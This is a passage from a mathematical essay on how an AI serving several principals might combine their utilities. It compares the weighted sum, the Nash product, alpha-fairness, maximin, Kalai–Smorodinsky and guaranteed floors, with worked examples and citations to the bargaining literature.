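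The optimum also moves continuously as the weights change. To see why, start at Bob's end of the frontier and move toward Alice's. Let $s$ be the frontier's steepness at each point. Moving further stops being worthwhile when Alice's next unit counts exactly as much as the $s$ units it costs Bob, which happens when

$$\frac{w_A}{w_B} = s\,\frac{g_A}{g_B}.$$

As we move along the frontier in Alice's favor, her gain rises and Bob's falls, so $g_A/g_B$ keeps rising. The steepness $s$ never decreases, because lotteries rule out dents in the frontier. The right-hand side therefore rises all the way, and each ratio of weights corresponds to a single point. On a straight stretch, $s$ is constant while the ratio of gains changes, so the optimum slides along the stretch as the weights change. At a kink, the gains are constant while $s$ passes through a range of values, so the optimum stays where it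 is for a range of weights. The optimum therefore never jumps, whereas the weighted sum's optimum can jump across a straight stretch because its condition, $w_A/w_B = s$, lacks the ratio of gains.

On the cake's frontier, the weighted sum and the product both give the even split when Alice's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3. Outside this range they differ. At a weight of 0.8, the weighted sum gives Alice the whole cake, while the product gives a 60 percent chance of an even split and a 40 percent chance that Alice gets everything, for expected utilities of 24 and 12.

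Suppose an outcome gives each principal $i$ a gain of $g_i$ and is optimal for the weighted sum with weights $\phi_i$. For any number of principals, the weights that make it optimal for the product are proportional to $g_i\phi_i$. If every $g_i$ and $\phi_i$ is positive, the outcome is the product's only optimum, though many others may tie with it under the weighted sum.

The AI's choice can fail to be continuous in the weights when some of them reach zero. Suppose the AI decides how much of one 100-dollar fund to give Alice and how to divide a separate 100 dollars between Bob and Carol. If Bob's and Carol's weights shrink toward zero in a 60:40 ratio, their shares remain 60 and 40 dollars. If their weights stay equal as they shrink, the shares remain 50 and 50. No tie-breaking rule for weights of exactly zero can match both divisions. One remedy is to reserve a small part of the total weight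 and distribute it equally among everyone, so that nobody's weight reaches zero.

### Why units do not matter

Measuring Bob's money in half-dollars reversed the outcome under the weighted sum. Under the product, the same change multiplies every division's score by $2^{0.49}$, so the best division is still 51–49. A 5 percent bonus on Bob's money, or a 5 percent error in estimating what each dollar is worth to him, also leaves the division unchanged.

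According to Rachmilevitch, when there are two principals, the equal-weight Nash outcome always lies between the outcome that maximizes the unweighted sum and the one that gives both people numerically equal gains. If we count Bob's money in half-dollars, maximizing the sum gives Alice nothing, and equalizing the gains gives her 66.67 dollars. If we count hers in half-dollars instead, maximizing the sum gives her 100 dollars, and equalizing the gains gives her 33.33. The Nash division gives her 50 dollars in both cases. With three or more principals, a person's Nash payoff can be higher than their payoff under either of the other two outcomes.

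Because the Nash product's choice doesn't depend on the scale of each person's utility, it can ignore differences in what is at stake. Imagine one dose of a medicine that would save Alice's life or cure Bob's headache. If each of them cares only about getting the dose, both have a utility of 1 with it and 0 without it, and an AI that maximizes the Nash product with equal weights tosses a coin. Their preferences over lotteries do not show that Alice has more at stake. We can raise her weight to reflect the stakes, but even with a weight of 0.99 for Alice and 0.01 for Bob, the AI gives Bob a 1 percent chance of the dose.

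Payments between the principals can supply some of the missing information. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* considers 100 tokens, each worth a cent to Alice and ten million dollars to Bob. If the AI can only divide the tokens, maximizing the Nash product gives each person 50, worth 50 cents to Alice and 500 million dollars to Bob. If Bob can pay Alice, he takes all the tokens and gives her 500 million dollars, and both do at least as well as before. According to the essay, the mistake was leaving payments out of the feasible set. A commenter doubted that Alice deserves half the money when Bob's ability to exchange the tokens creates nearly all of it. The author replied that the money depends equally on both people's agreement, but accepted that Bob should first recover any costs of acquiring that ability. Payments also measure only what people can afford, so if Alice were poor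 and Bob rich, he could outbid her for the medicine.

### Why the zero point does matter

If Alice would have 20 dollars without an agreement and Bob none, the equal-weight AI maximizes $(x-20)(100-x)$ and gives her 60 dollars. Each of them gains 40 over the zero point. In general, when both value money linearly, Alice receives

$$d_A + w_A(100 - d_A - d_B),$$

her zero point plus her weight's share of whatever remains after both zero points. Unlike the weighted sum, the Nash product never leaves anyone worse off than if they had stayed out, provided the AI has the right zero points.

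Choosing the zero points can require a judgment about rights. Suppose Alice's factory earns an extra 60 dollars by polluting a river, and the pollution does 100 dollars of damage to Bob's land. If the zero point is a polluted river, the AI keeps the river clean and has Bob pay Alice 80 dollars, so each is 20 dollars better off than with the pollution. If the zero point is a clean river, the river stays clean and Bob pays nothing, since Alice's profit would not cover his damage. The axioms do not determine which zero point is right.

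### Threats

With equal weights, Alice gains 50 cents in the agreement for each dollar she adds to her own fallback or takes away from Bob's. Nash excluded the second possibility in 1950 by assuming that neither person could affect the other without consent. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to cases in which the two sides choose threats, and those threats determine their fallbacks.

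*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Diffractor, examines how a rule closely related to the Nash product, one that splits the surplus equally, rewards threats. If one side acquires an option that the other would pay 1,000 dollars to avoid, the first side can demand 500 dollars for not using it. The threat is profitable even if nobody carries it out, so each side has a reason to develop ever nastier options.

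Diffractor proposes counting only fallbacks that each side would choose if talks failed. The zero point would be a correlated equilibrium. This is a joint plan, possibly coordinated by a shared random signal, in which neither side could gain by departing from its part. A threat that also hurts the side making it would usually not count. Diffractor acknowledges that there are often many such equilibria, with no obvious way to choose between them, and that it is unclear how to extend the idea to more than two sides.

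Commenters objected that someone who can commit in advance to carrying out a threat has a reason to do so, and the threatened outcome is then what would really happen if negotiations failed. People might also change their preferences before bargaining to get a better equilibrium. Another suggestion was to use the observed consequences of failed negotiations, but if negotiations always succeed, there are none to observe.

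The zero point can also be defined without conflict, as each principal's expected utility from a lottery that picks one principal at random to control the AI alone. For the cake this gives (15, 15), and the AI can improve on it by choosing the even split. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) uses this random-dictator zero point for bargaining between moral theories.

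Thomas Cederborg identified a danger in this approach in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. In one version, people's delegates negotiate, and if they fail to agree, a randomly chosen person dictates the outcome. Suppose one person in a hundred sincerely wants the others to suffer. The others' zero point then includes a 1 percent chance of the worst outcome this person can devise, and the worse that outcome is, the more they would concede to avoid it. Diffractor's test would not help, because this person is not bluffing. Cederborg suggests giving each person meaningful influence over whether the AI adopts preferences that concern them.

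With three or more principals, groups can also threaten to act without the rest. Ray and Vohra (2024) derive a version of the Nash product in which such threats restrict the possible agreements but do not change the zero points. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol divide 90 dollars, and Alice and Bob could get 25 each without Carol. An equal division already gives them 30 each, so their threat has no effect. If we instead set Alice's and Bob's zero points at 25 dollars, they would get 38.33 each and Carol would get 13.33.

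The designers of a shared AI could also fix the zero points in advance, for instance at what each principal owned before anyone knew about the negotiations. Threats made after that would not affect the objective. But a principal whose real fallback is better than the AI's offer can still refuse to take part. Suppose the AI sets both zero points at no money and offers an even split. Alice will decline if she could get 60 dollars alone.

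### Without lotteries

Suppose the AI must choose between (10, 1), (1, 10) and (3, 3), with both zero points at 0 and equal weights. The products are 10, 10 and 9, so it chooses one of the lopsided outcomes. It chooses (10, 1) if Alice's weight is 0.51 and (1, 10) if her weight is 0.49. A small change in the weights can therefore switch which principal is favored, which the product avoided on the 100-dollar frontier, although the less favored principal still gains 1.

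A fair lottery over the first two outcomes gives expected utilities of (5.5, 5.5) and a product of 30.25, well above the others. If Alice's weight rises to 0.51, the AI raises the chance of (10, 1) only from 50 percent to about 51.2 percent.

Even without lotteries, the product can favor a compromise if the compromise is good enough. In this example, the middle outcome would win if it gave each person more than $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.16. Among the wealth-management options (1, 1/4), (1/4, 1) and (3/5, 3/5), the products are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.36, so the AI chooses the third, which does not maximize any weighted sum. *Pure Strategy Nash Bargaining Solutions* (Tesfatsion, 1975) identifies a broad class of two-person problems that have a unique Nash solution even though the feasible set need not be convex.

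### When somebody cannot gain

If Carol cannot gain from anything the AI does, her factor is zero for every outcome, and so is the whole product. The AI then has no reason to prefer splitting 100 dollars evenly between Alice and Bob over burning the money. Nash avoided this case by considering only situations in which both people could gain.

The usual fix is to leave Carol out of the product but still require that she not end up below her zero point. The AI also needs a rule for cases where each person could gain but not all at once, as with two hats for three people and no lotteries. It can first maximize the number of people who gain, then the product of their gains. It would then hand out both hats, though one person would still get none. The rule also puts tiny gains for three people ahead of enormous gains for two.

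Adding a small constant to every gain keeps the product above zero, but the result then depends on the units, and corner solutions become easier to reach. If we add $c$ dollars to both people's gains in the 100-dollar example, with weights of 0.51 and 0.49, Alice gets $51 + 0.02c$ dollars. At $c = 1$ she gets two cents more than she would without the constant, and at $c = 2{,}450$ she gets all 100 dollars.

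Leaving someone out of the product can make the allocation jump. Suppose each dollar the AI spends on Carol benefits her by only a hundredth of a cent. Because the units of utility do not affect the allocation, an AI with equal weights for all three people still spends 33.33 dollars on her, for a benefit of a third of a cent. If her benefit per dollar falls to zero, she drops out of the product, and Alice and Bob get 50 dollars each.

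## How much curvature is enough, and the alternatives of maximin and floors

The weighted sum and the Nash product belong to a family of aggregators with one adjustable number, $\alpha$, which sets how quickly further gains lose value. If $g_i$ is a principal's gain over the zero point and $w_i$ their weight, the AI maximizes

$$\sum_i w_i\,\frac{g_i^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha},$$

or $\sum_i w_i\log g_i$ when $\alpha = 1$. One more unit for a principal then counts $w_i/g_i^{\alpha}$. At $\alpha = 0$ this is the weighted sum, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is the Nash product. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, the AI ends up maximizing the smallest gain, a rule called maximin.

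Economists associate this power family with Anthony Atkinson's work on inequality from around 1970. Network engineers use it to divide bandwidth and call it $\alpha$-fairness. Research on AI assistants also uses it. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) applies it to how a generative AI tool should respond to and question varied users. In *GTAlign*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant on the square root of the product of the user's welfare and the model's, because a linear sum rewards a gain to either side no matter how unbalanced the result is.

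### From the sum to maximin in one example

Suppose the AI divides 100 units of a resource between Alice and Bob. It weights their utilities equally, and each has zero utility if they receive nothing. Each unit of the resource gives Alice 1 unit of utility or Bob 3, and we assume that their utilities are comparable. Raising Alice's utility by 1 therefore lowers Bob's by 3.

Chen and Hooker (2020), in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model*, give the rate at which the family trades one person's utility for another's. If Bob is better off, the AI will take up to $(u_B/u_A)^{\alpha}$ units from him to give Alice one. It stops when this rate equals the actual cost of 3, so that

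$$\frac{u_B}{u_A} = 3^{1/\alpha}.$$

Bob gets 3 units of utility from each unit of the resource, so the ratio of his resources to hers is a third of the ratio of their utilities, or $3^{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}$. In general, the AI gives each principal a share of the resource proportional to $k^{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}$, where $k$ is the utility that principal gets per unit.

| $\alpha$ | Alice's units | Bob's utility | Total utility | Share of the highest total lost |
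|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0 | 300 | 300 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 289 | 293 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 25 | 225 | 250 | 17% |
| 1 (Nash product) | 50 | 150 | 200 | 33% |
| 2 | 63 | 110 | 173 | 42% |
| no limit (maximin) | 75 | 75 | 150 | 50% |

The AI gives more of the resource to whoever gets more out of it when $\alpha$ is below 1, and to whoever gets less out of it when $\alpha$ is above 1. When $\alpha = 1$, $k$ doesn't affect the allocation.

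Every positive $\alpha$ gives Alice something, but at $\alpha = 0.1$ Bob still gets over 99.9 percent of the resource and Alice gets about a two-hundredth of a unit. Giving her at least 10 units requires an $\alpha$ of at least 1/3, but that figure holds only for this frontier. If Bob got 30 units of utility per unit of resource instead of 3, an $\alpha$ of 1/3 would leave Alice with a ninth of a unit, and getting her to 10 would take an $\alpha$ of about 0.61. For any fixed $\alpha$ below 1, her share shrinks toward zero as Bob's advantage grows. The Nash product, which corresponds to $\alpha = 1$, has the least curvature that protects her share however large his advantage becomes.

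Chen and Hooker object that $\alpha$ is hard to choose because it has no apparent meaning apart from its role in the formula. The exchange rate helps a little, since a designer can consider how many units the AI may take from someone twice as well off to give the other person one unit, which is $2^{\alpha}$. But $\alpha = 1$ sets this rate at 2 and also sets a rate of 100 for someone a hundred times as well off, and people who accept the first rate may reject the second.

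Except at $\alpha = 1$, the result also depends on how the AI compares Alice's utility with Bob's. Suppose the AI comes to believe that Bob gets 6 units of utility per unit of resource. Alice's allocation then drops from 25 units to 14 at $\alpha = 0.5$, but rises from 63 to 71 at $\alpha = 2$. So a principal who can influence the estimate has reason to exaggerate their benefit per unit if $\alpha$ is below 1 and to understate it if $\alpha$ is above 1. Honest errors matter most when $\alpha$ is near zero. If two people benefit equally but the AI overrates one of them by 5 percent, that person gets 5 percent more than the other at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 55 percent more at $\alpha = 0.1$.

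The principals' own utilities can also be curved. Chen and Hooker (2021), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, ask designers of AI systems to choose a utility function for each person and, separately, a formula that combines them. If Alice and Bob each value $x$ dollars at $x^a$, an AI that maximizes the weighted sum divides money as it would if they valued money linearly and it used $\alpha = 1 - a$, so the earlier table of shares under diminishing returns applies to both cases. The two kinds of curvature have different justifications, though. Curvature in Bob's utility describes how much he gains from another dollar, while curvature in the combining formula sets how much priority he should have given that gain.

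### Testing for a corner

The same comparison of marginal values works for any aggregator of the form $\sum_i w_i f(g_i)$ in which $f$ is increasing and concave. Start at the efficient outcome where Alice gains nothing and Bob's gain is $G$. The first small gain for Alice adds $w_A f'(0)$ per unit. Each unit costs Bob $s$ units, and each of those was worth $w_B f'(G)$. If the AI can use lotteries, leaving Alice with nothing is optimal exactly when

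$$w_A f'(0) \le s\,w_B f'(G).$$

For the weighted sum, $f'$ is 1 everywhere, so the test reduces to comparing the ratio of weights with the steepness of the frontier, as before. If $f'(0)$ is infinite, as it is for the power family whenever $\alpha$ is above zero, the inequality can't hold and the AI never chooses a corner.

Concavity by itself guarantees much less, because it only makes $f'(G)$ smaller than $f'(0)$, and the difference may be too small to produce a compromise. One concave aggregator adds up $1 - e^{-u/c}$ for each person, where $u$ is the person's utility and $c$ is a constant in the same units. Each further unit of utility counts in proportion to $e^{-u/c}$. At $c = 300$, when Bob has all 100 units of the resource and a utility of 300, his last unit of utility still counts 37 percent as much as Alice's first. Because he gets three units of utility from each unit of the resource,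 his last unit of the resource counts 110 percent as much as Alice's first would, so the AI leaves her with nothing. At $c = 100$, Bob's last unit of utility counts only 5 percent as much as Alice's first, and she ends up with about 47.5 units of the resource.

With this aggregator, Alice gets $75 - 0.275c$ units until $c$ reaches about 273, and nothing beyond that. The AI comes close to maximin when $c$ is small and to maximizing the sum when $c$ is large. The split also depends on the total being divided. At $c = 300$, Alice gets none of 100 units but 668 of 1,000. The power family divides both amounts in the same proportions, which is a practical reason to prefer it when nobody knows in advance how much the AI will control.

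### Maximin, leximin and Kalai–Smorodinsky

Maximin depends only on the smallest gain, so it doesn't always rule out waste. Suppose nothing can raise Carol's utility above 10. Maximin then ranks an outcome where Alice, Bob and Carol all have 10 equal to one where Carol has 10 and Alice and Bob have 50 each. Leximin breaks such ties by choosing, among the outcomes that are best for the worst-off person, those that are best for the second worst-off, and so on. (Chen and Hooker call this rule leximax.) Leximin is always efficient, and it never chooses a corner if some outcome gives everybody a gain.

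The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each principal the same fraction of their largest possible gain, measures people against their own maximum. If $d_i$ is a principal's zero point and $m_i$ the most they could get, the AI finds the largest fraction $\beta$ for which it can give everyone

$$d_i + \beta(m_i - d_i).$$

With two principals, this is maximin applied to fractions of the maximum instead of to raw utilities, as Cao, Ding and Granot point out in *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2023).

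These rules lead to different allocations if Bob has no use for more than 30 of the 100 units, so that his utility can't exceed 90.

| Rule | Alice's units | Bob's units | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted sum | 70 | 30 | 160 |
| Nash product | 70 | 30 | 160 |
| Maximin | 75 | 25 | 150 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 77 | 23 | 146 |

The plain sum, which gave Alice nothing before, now gives her 70 units because Bob's three-to-one advantage ends at his thirtieth unit. The Nash product would otherwise give Bob 50 units, but for the same reason it now gives him 30. Both rules give Bob everything he wants, so this is his dictatorship point, even though Alice still gets 70 units. Bob's limit doesn't affect maximin, which still equalizes their utilities at 75.

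The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the worst for Bob. Without the limit on his wants, it would give each of them 50 units. Because he can use only 30 units, his maximum utility falls from 300 to 90, and the AI gives him about 23 units so that both get 77 percent of their maximum. Bob loses more than half his allocation because he is easy to satisfy, and he gets less than he could use.

With three or more principals, the solution can also be wasteful. Suppose Alice and Bob divide 100 dollars, and Carol has a separate fund of 100 dollars that nobody else can use. The solution gives all three the same fraction of their maximum. Alice and Bob can each get at most half, so Carol also gets half, and 50 dollars of her fund is left unspent. A leximin version, which keeps raising the fractions of those who can still gain, gives her the whole fund.

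Chen and Hooker describe a worse failure, in which one person can gain only if the others do not. Suppose the AI has time for only one of two indivisible projects, one that serves Alice and Bob and one that serves Carol, and can't use lotteries. The only equal fraction of their maximum gains it can give all three is zero, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule has it do nothing. Leximin would choose the project for Alice and Bob. If lotteries were allowed, Kalai–Smorodinsky would give each project a chance of one half.

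### The principal who is hardest to please

Critics of maximin object that it can give nearly all of a resource to whoever is hardest to please. If Alice gets only a hundredth of a unit of utility from each unit of the resource, and Bob still gets 3, maximin gives Alice 99.7 of the 100 units. Both end up with a utility of about 1, although Bob would have had 300 if he had received all the units. Maximizing the Nash product would still split the resource evenly.

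Maximin also doesn't account for how many people want each option. Suppose the AI divides a budget between a park that 100 people enjoy and a private project that only Carol wants, and each person's utility is the share of the budget spent on what they like. Maximin gives Carol half the budget, $\alpha = 2$ gives her 1/11, the Nash product gives her 1/101, and an unweighted sum gives her nothing.

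The standard defense of maximin comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who imagined people choosing the rules of their society from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing who they would turn out to be. As Chen and Hooker summarize his argument, no rational person would accept a policy that leaves her the worst off unless she would have been even worse off under every alternative. But Rawls meant this only for designing social institutions, and only for what he called primary goods, the things any rational person would want. If the AI compares what people receive instead of how satisfied they are, Alice gains nothing by being hard to please, and each of the two people gets 50 units.

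This answers the objection about expensive tastes, but Alice may get little from each unit because she is ill and needs costly treatment, and a rule that counts only units treats her illness the same as a taste for champagne. The rule also doesn't solve the problem with the park, which comes from the numbers.

Another response is to limit how much the AI will give up for the worst-off person. The simplest version maximizes

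$$(1-\lambda)(u_A + u_B) + \lambda\min(u_A, u_B).$$

This helps less than it seems to. In the example where Bob gets 3 units of utility per unit of resource, Alice gets nothing if $\lambda$ is below 2/3 and 75 units, the same as Bob, if it is above. The AI doesn't strictly prefer anything in between at any value of $\lambda$.

A more elaborate formula by Hooker and Williams, which Chen and Hooker take as their starting point, behaves the same way here. It maximizes total utility when the gap between two people is at least some threshold $\Delta$, and otherwise gives priority to the worse off. The formula is attractive because $\Delta$ has a practical meaning, which is how far above the worst-off person someone can be and still count as disadvantaged. It does better on a curved frontier, but on this one Alice gets nothing when $\Delta$ is below 150 and 75 units when it is above 150.

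*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) considers average utility minus a multiple of the standard deviation, which measures how far utilities spread around the average. With two people, the outcome that maximizes this objective also jumps, at a multiple of 1/2. At multiples above 1, the objective can even rank both people having 10 above one having 10 and the other 50.

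All three formulas consist of flat pieces that meet along a line where the two people's utilities are equal or differ by a fixed amount. On a flat frontier, their optimum therefore behaves like the weighted sum's. They penalize inequality but don't trade it off gradually, which requires a curved aggregator.

### What compromise costs in total utility

The last column of the table for the power family shows the price of fairness, which Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011) named in *The Price of Fairness*. This is the share of the highest achievable total utility that the AI gives up by following a fair rule. In that example, it is one third for the Nash product.

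With two principals whose maximum utilities are equal, the loss in total utility is far smaller. Cao and colleagues prove that maximizing the Nash product then never loses more than 6.7 percent of the highest possible total. The loss reaches this limit when, for example, the frontier runs straight from (0, 1), the best point for Bob, to (1, 0.268), the best for Alice. The highest total is 1.268, at Alice's end. Maximizing the Nash product gives (0.683, 0.5), for a total of 1.183. Maximin gives (0.577, 0.577), which loses 8.9 percent.

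The two figures for the Nash product, a third and 6.7 percent, differ because the first example assumes that Bob's maximum of 300 really is three times Alice's 100. If we rescale both to a maximum of 1, each unit Alice gains takes one unit from Bob, so every efficient division has the same total, including the even split. Whether to rescale depends on what the numbers measure. Cao and colleagues note that giving everybody the same maximum loses nothing when utilities only represent preferences. When utilities measure years of life, hours of delay or money, the differences between the maxima are real, and so is the loss in total utility.

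The loss in total utility can be large when there are many principals and one of them benefits far more than the rest. Suppose ten people divide a resource that they all value linearly, and one gets vastly more from each unit than the other nine. The Nash product gives each person a tenth of it, so about 90 percent of the possible total is lost. With $n$ people the loss approaches $1 - 1/n$, and Cao and colleagues show that the worst cases grow at this rate in general. They obtain the same rate for maximin, but only because they apply it to fractions of each person's maximum. Applied to raw utilities, maximin already lost over 99 percent of the total in the two-person case where Alice was hard to please. The number of principals matters even when their maxima are equal, and *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities* (2026) points to worst-case bounds under which the efficiency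 loss may approach the entire total as more agents join.

Worst cases may be rare. Cao and colleagues mention a study of the American heart transplant system in which the Nash product reduced total utility less than maximin did, as expected from theory.

An AI whose objective depends on how utility is distributed also needs to know more about the people it serves. Ge and colleagues model a large population in which each person's utility depends linearly on the features of an option. Asking each person to compare one pair of options is enough to find the option with the highest average utility. It is not enough to find how widely utilities are spread, however many people answer, because the same answers can fit populations that disagree mildly or strongly. Two comparisons per person are enough for that, and so is one if people also say whether their preference is strong.

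### Guaranteed floors

A designer can also keep the sum without adding curvature and set a minimum utility, or floor, for each principal. The AI then maximizes total utility among the outcomes that give everyone at least their floor. In the example where Bob gets 3 units of utility per unit of resource, if Alice's floor is 20, the AI gives her exactly 20 units of resource and Bob 80, for a total utility of 260.

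Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove that a floor acts like extra weight. Their model assumes that each person's utility is linear in a fixed set of features of the AI's choices, which makes the sum linear over a convex feasible set. If some outcome satisfies all the floors, there are extra weights $\eta_i \ge 0$ such that the AI's choice also maximizes

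$$\sum_i (w_i + \eta_i)\,u_i,$$

and $\eta_i$ is zero for anyone who ends up above their floor. A floor thus changes the weights only for people who would otherwise fall below it.

With weights of 1 for both, a unit of resource adds 3 to the sum if it goes to Bob and 1 if it goes to Alice. For 20 units to be Alice's optimal share, a unit must add the same amount whoever gets it, so her weight must be 3, which is an extra weight of 2. The extra weight is also the amount by which the unweighted total falls for each unit added to the floor. Raising the floor from 20 to 21 lowers that total from 260 to 258.

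When the frontier is flat or made of flat pieces, the AI has to keep the floor itself as a constraint. Wojtowicz and colleagues conclude that a designer could implement the floor as an ordinary weighted sum with the extra weights included, but that sum can't enforce the floor on a flat frontier. With weights of 3 and 1, every division of the 100 units ties, so the AI has no reason to choose the one that gives Alice 20. A frontier made of flat pieces has the same problem, because a binding floor is usually met at a point inside one of them.

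A floor limits the harm from the weighted sum's sudden reversals. If Alice and Bob divide 100 dollars with linear utilities and each has a floor of 30, a small change in the weights can still move the outcome from 70–30 to 30–70, but no further. The weighted sum still gives every dollar above the floors to whoever has the larger weight.

Most of the decision therefore lies in choosing the floors. Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest several:

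- what each person would get from a model that chooses at random;
- a level that limits each person's loss to a given fraction of the most they could gain;
- what each person could expect if the AI followed a principal drawn at random;
- the highest level that the AI can guarantee to everyone at once.

The last of these turns the floor into maximin, which gives Alice and Bob 75 each in the 3-to-1 example. The third leaves the AI no choice in that example. A fair draw gives Alice an expected utility of 50 and Bob 150, and since that is already efficient, no other outcome satisfies both floors. Where the frontier bulges outward, the draw falls inside it, so the AI can raise the total while still meeting both floors.

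Floors can also conflict. If Alice and Bob each had a floor of 80, she would need 80 units and he would need almost 27, but there are only 100. A concave aggregator always returns an answer, but a designer who uses floors needs a rule for lowering them when the AI can't meet them all. When Wojtowicz and colleagues applied their method to data on human choices, average welfare fell as they tightened the floors.

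### Comparing principals by what they rank lower

Every rule in this section except the Nash product and Kalai–Smorodinsky needs a way to compare Alice's utility with Bob's. *Compromise by "Multimatum"* (Echenique and Núñez, 2026) builds a common scale from rankings alone. A policy's utility to a person is the share of all possible policies that the person ranks no higher than that policy. If Alice likes a policy at least as well as 80 percent of the possible policies, its utility to her is 0.8. The compromise is the policy that maximizes the smaller of the two people's utilities on this scale.

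Suppose the policies are the numbers from 0 to 1, and Alice wants a low number while Bob wants a high one. Policy $x$ is then worth $1 - x$ to Alice and $x$ to Bob, whatever utility functions they started with. The two utilities always add up to 1, so an unweighted sum on this scale ranks every policy equally. Maximin selects the compromise, 1/2, because any other policy gives either Alice or Bob less than 1/2.

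Echenique and Núñez also describe a procedure, the multimatum, that leads two people to this compromise even if the third party running it knows nothing about their preferences. Alice first proposes a set of policies. Bob can either make the final choice from that set or reject it and propose another at least as large, from which Alice must then choose.

In the example, suppose Alice proposes all the policies from 0 to $m$. If Bob accepts, he picks $m$. If he rejects, his best reply is to offer the policies from $1-m$ to 1, from which Alice picks $1-m$. He accepts only if $m$ is at least 1/2. With a smaller $m$, he would reject and Alice would end up with a policy above 1/2, so she offers the policies from 0 to 1/2 and he picks 1/2. Echenique and Núñez prove that, under mild conditions on the preferences, the procedure always ends in such a compromise when both people look ahead.

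Both the rule and the procedure depend on how one measures the set of policies. Suppose Alice wants a small square garden and Bob wants a large one, and the sides can be anything up to 10 meters. If we measure the options by side length, the compromise is a side of 5 meters, which gives an area of 25 square meters. If we measure them by area, the compromise is 50 square meters, with sides of about 7.07 meters. Alice's and Bob's preferences are the same in both cases, so whoever chooses how to measure the options can change the compromise.

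The rule also doesn't account for how strongly people feel. If Alice barely cares about the garden and Bob cares a great deal, the outcome is still halfway between what they want. The results cover only two principals, so an AI that serves three would need another procedure. It could still use the same scale and maximize the smallest of the three utilities.

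## Whether well-chosen weights can rescue the weighted sum

The principals could keep the weighted sum and bargain over its weights instead of using floors or concave aggregators. They would agree on a compromise, find weights that make it optimal, and build an AI that maximizes the resulting sum. If the AI can use lotteries, suitable weights always exist. On a flat frontier, however, those weights make every point on the frontier equally good, so the AI has no reason to choose the compromise over the others.

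### Every compromise has supporting weights

On a convex feasible set, every efficient outcome maximizes some weighted sum, possibly tied with others. Its supporting weights are those that give the sliding line the same slope as the frontier at that point. On a flat frontier, all the compromises share the same supporting weights. For the 100 units of a resource that are each worth 1 unit of utility to Alice and 3 to Bob, weights of 3 for Alice and 1 for Bob make every division tie. Alice and Bob would have written down these weights whether they had agreed on 50–50, 70–30 or 95–5, so the weights are consistent with their compromise but don't determine it.

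A second set of weights for breaking ties doesn't help. Che and colleagues study a procedure with several rounds, each of which maximizes a new weighted sum among the outcomes that survived the previous round. They prove that an outcome is efficient exactly when it survives some such sequence that ends with a positive weight for everyone, and that it never takes more rounds than there are principals. The extra rounds remove waste. If Alice can use only 50 of 100 dollars and Bob's weight is zero, the weighted sum is the same whether the AI gives Bob the other 50 or burns them, and a second round with a positive weight for Bob ensures that he gets them. But on a straight frontier each round keeps either every division or only one end, so an even split survives only if every other division does too.

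Alice and Bob could toss a coin before they build the AI to decide whether Alice's weight is 0.51 or 0.49. Each would then get 50 dollars on average from the 100-dollar fund. A lottery that favors Alice with probability 0.7 would give her 70 dollars on average. Both methods produce a compromise only in expectation, because the finished AI still gives all the money to one person.

### A scale on which the sum and the minimum agree

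One way to choose the scale is to use the Nash point, the outcome that maximizes the Nash product. If we rescale the utilities so that everyone gains 1 at this point, the Nash point also maximizes both the weighted sum and the smallest gain.

The proof generalizes the argument about the cake. Let the weights $w_i$ add up to 1, and suppose some feasible outcome gave gains $y_i$ with a weighted average of $1 + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is positive. The AI could choose this outcome with a small probability $p$ and the Nash point otherwise, so that principal $i$ gains $1 + p(y_i - 1)$. The logarithm of a number close to 1 is approximately that number minus 1, so

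$$\sum_i w_i \log\bigl(1 + p(y_i - 1)\bigr) \approx p\sum_i w_i(y_i - 1) = p\,\varepsilon.$$

At the Nash point this sum of logarithms is zero, so a sufficiently small $p$ would make it larger. That is impossible because the Nash point maximizes the sum. So no outcome has an average above 1, and the Nash point maximizes the weighted sum. It also maximizes the minimum, since an outcome that gave everyone more than 1 would have an average above 1.

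If no outcome has a weighted average above 1, then no principal can gain more than $1/w_i$ unless somebody else falls below their zero point. At the Nash point, each principal therefore receives at least a fraction $w_i$ of the most they could gain without pushing others below zero. For a principal with a weight of 0.3, that is at least 30 percent.

With three or more people, the Nash point may not be the only outcome that maximizes both the sum and the minimum on some scale. Suppose Alice and Bob divide 100 dollars, and Carol has a separate fund of 100 dollars that nobody else can use. Each dollar counts as 1/50 for Alice and Bob but only 1/1,000 for Carol, so her utility is at most 0.1. If Carol gets her whole fund, the equally weighted sum is the same however Alice and Bob divide their 100 dollars, and the minimum is 0.1 as long as each of them gets at least 5 dollars. A 90–10 division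 therefore maximizes both the sum and the minimum.

The Nash point is the only answer if we also require everyone to have the same gain on the new scale. Suppose everyone gains 1 at some outcome, and no outcome has a weighted average gain above 1. An average of logarithms is never larger than the logarithm of the average, so no outcome has a sum of logarithms above zero. The sum is zero when everyone gains 1, so that outcome is the Nash point.

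This result shows that the sum and maximin agree once the scale is right, but the rescaled sum still can't replace a rule that finds the Nash point, because we have to know that point before we can calculate the scale. On a flat frontier, the rescaled sum is also the same at every point, so only maximin selects one. In the example where Bob gets 3 units of utility per unit of resource, the new scale divides Alice's utility by 50 and Bob's by 150. The frontier then runs from (2, 0) to (0, 2), and the sum is 2 everywhere on it, while the minimum is highest at (1, 1).

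### What an error of one percent does

With weights of 0.51 and 0.49, it took an error of just over 4 percent to send all the money to Bob. With supporting weights, any error is enough. The table shows how the AI, using equal weights, divides 100 dollars if it overestimates Bob's utility by 1 percent.

| Value of $x$ dollars | Bob's share after a 1 percent error |
|---|---|
| $\log x$ | 50.2% |
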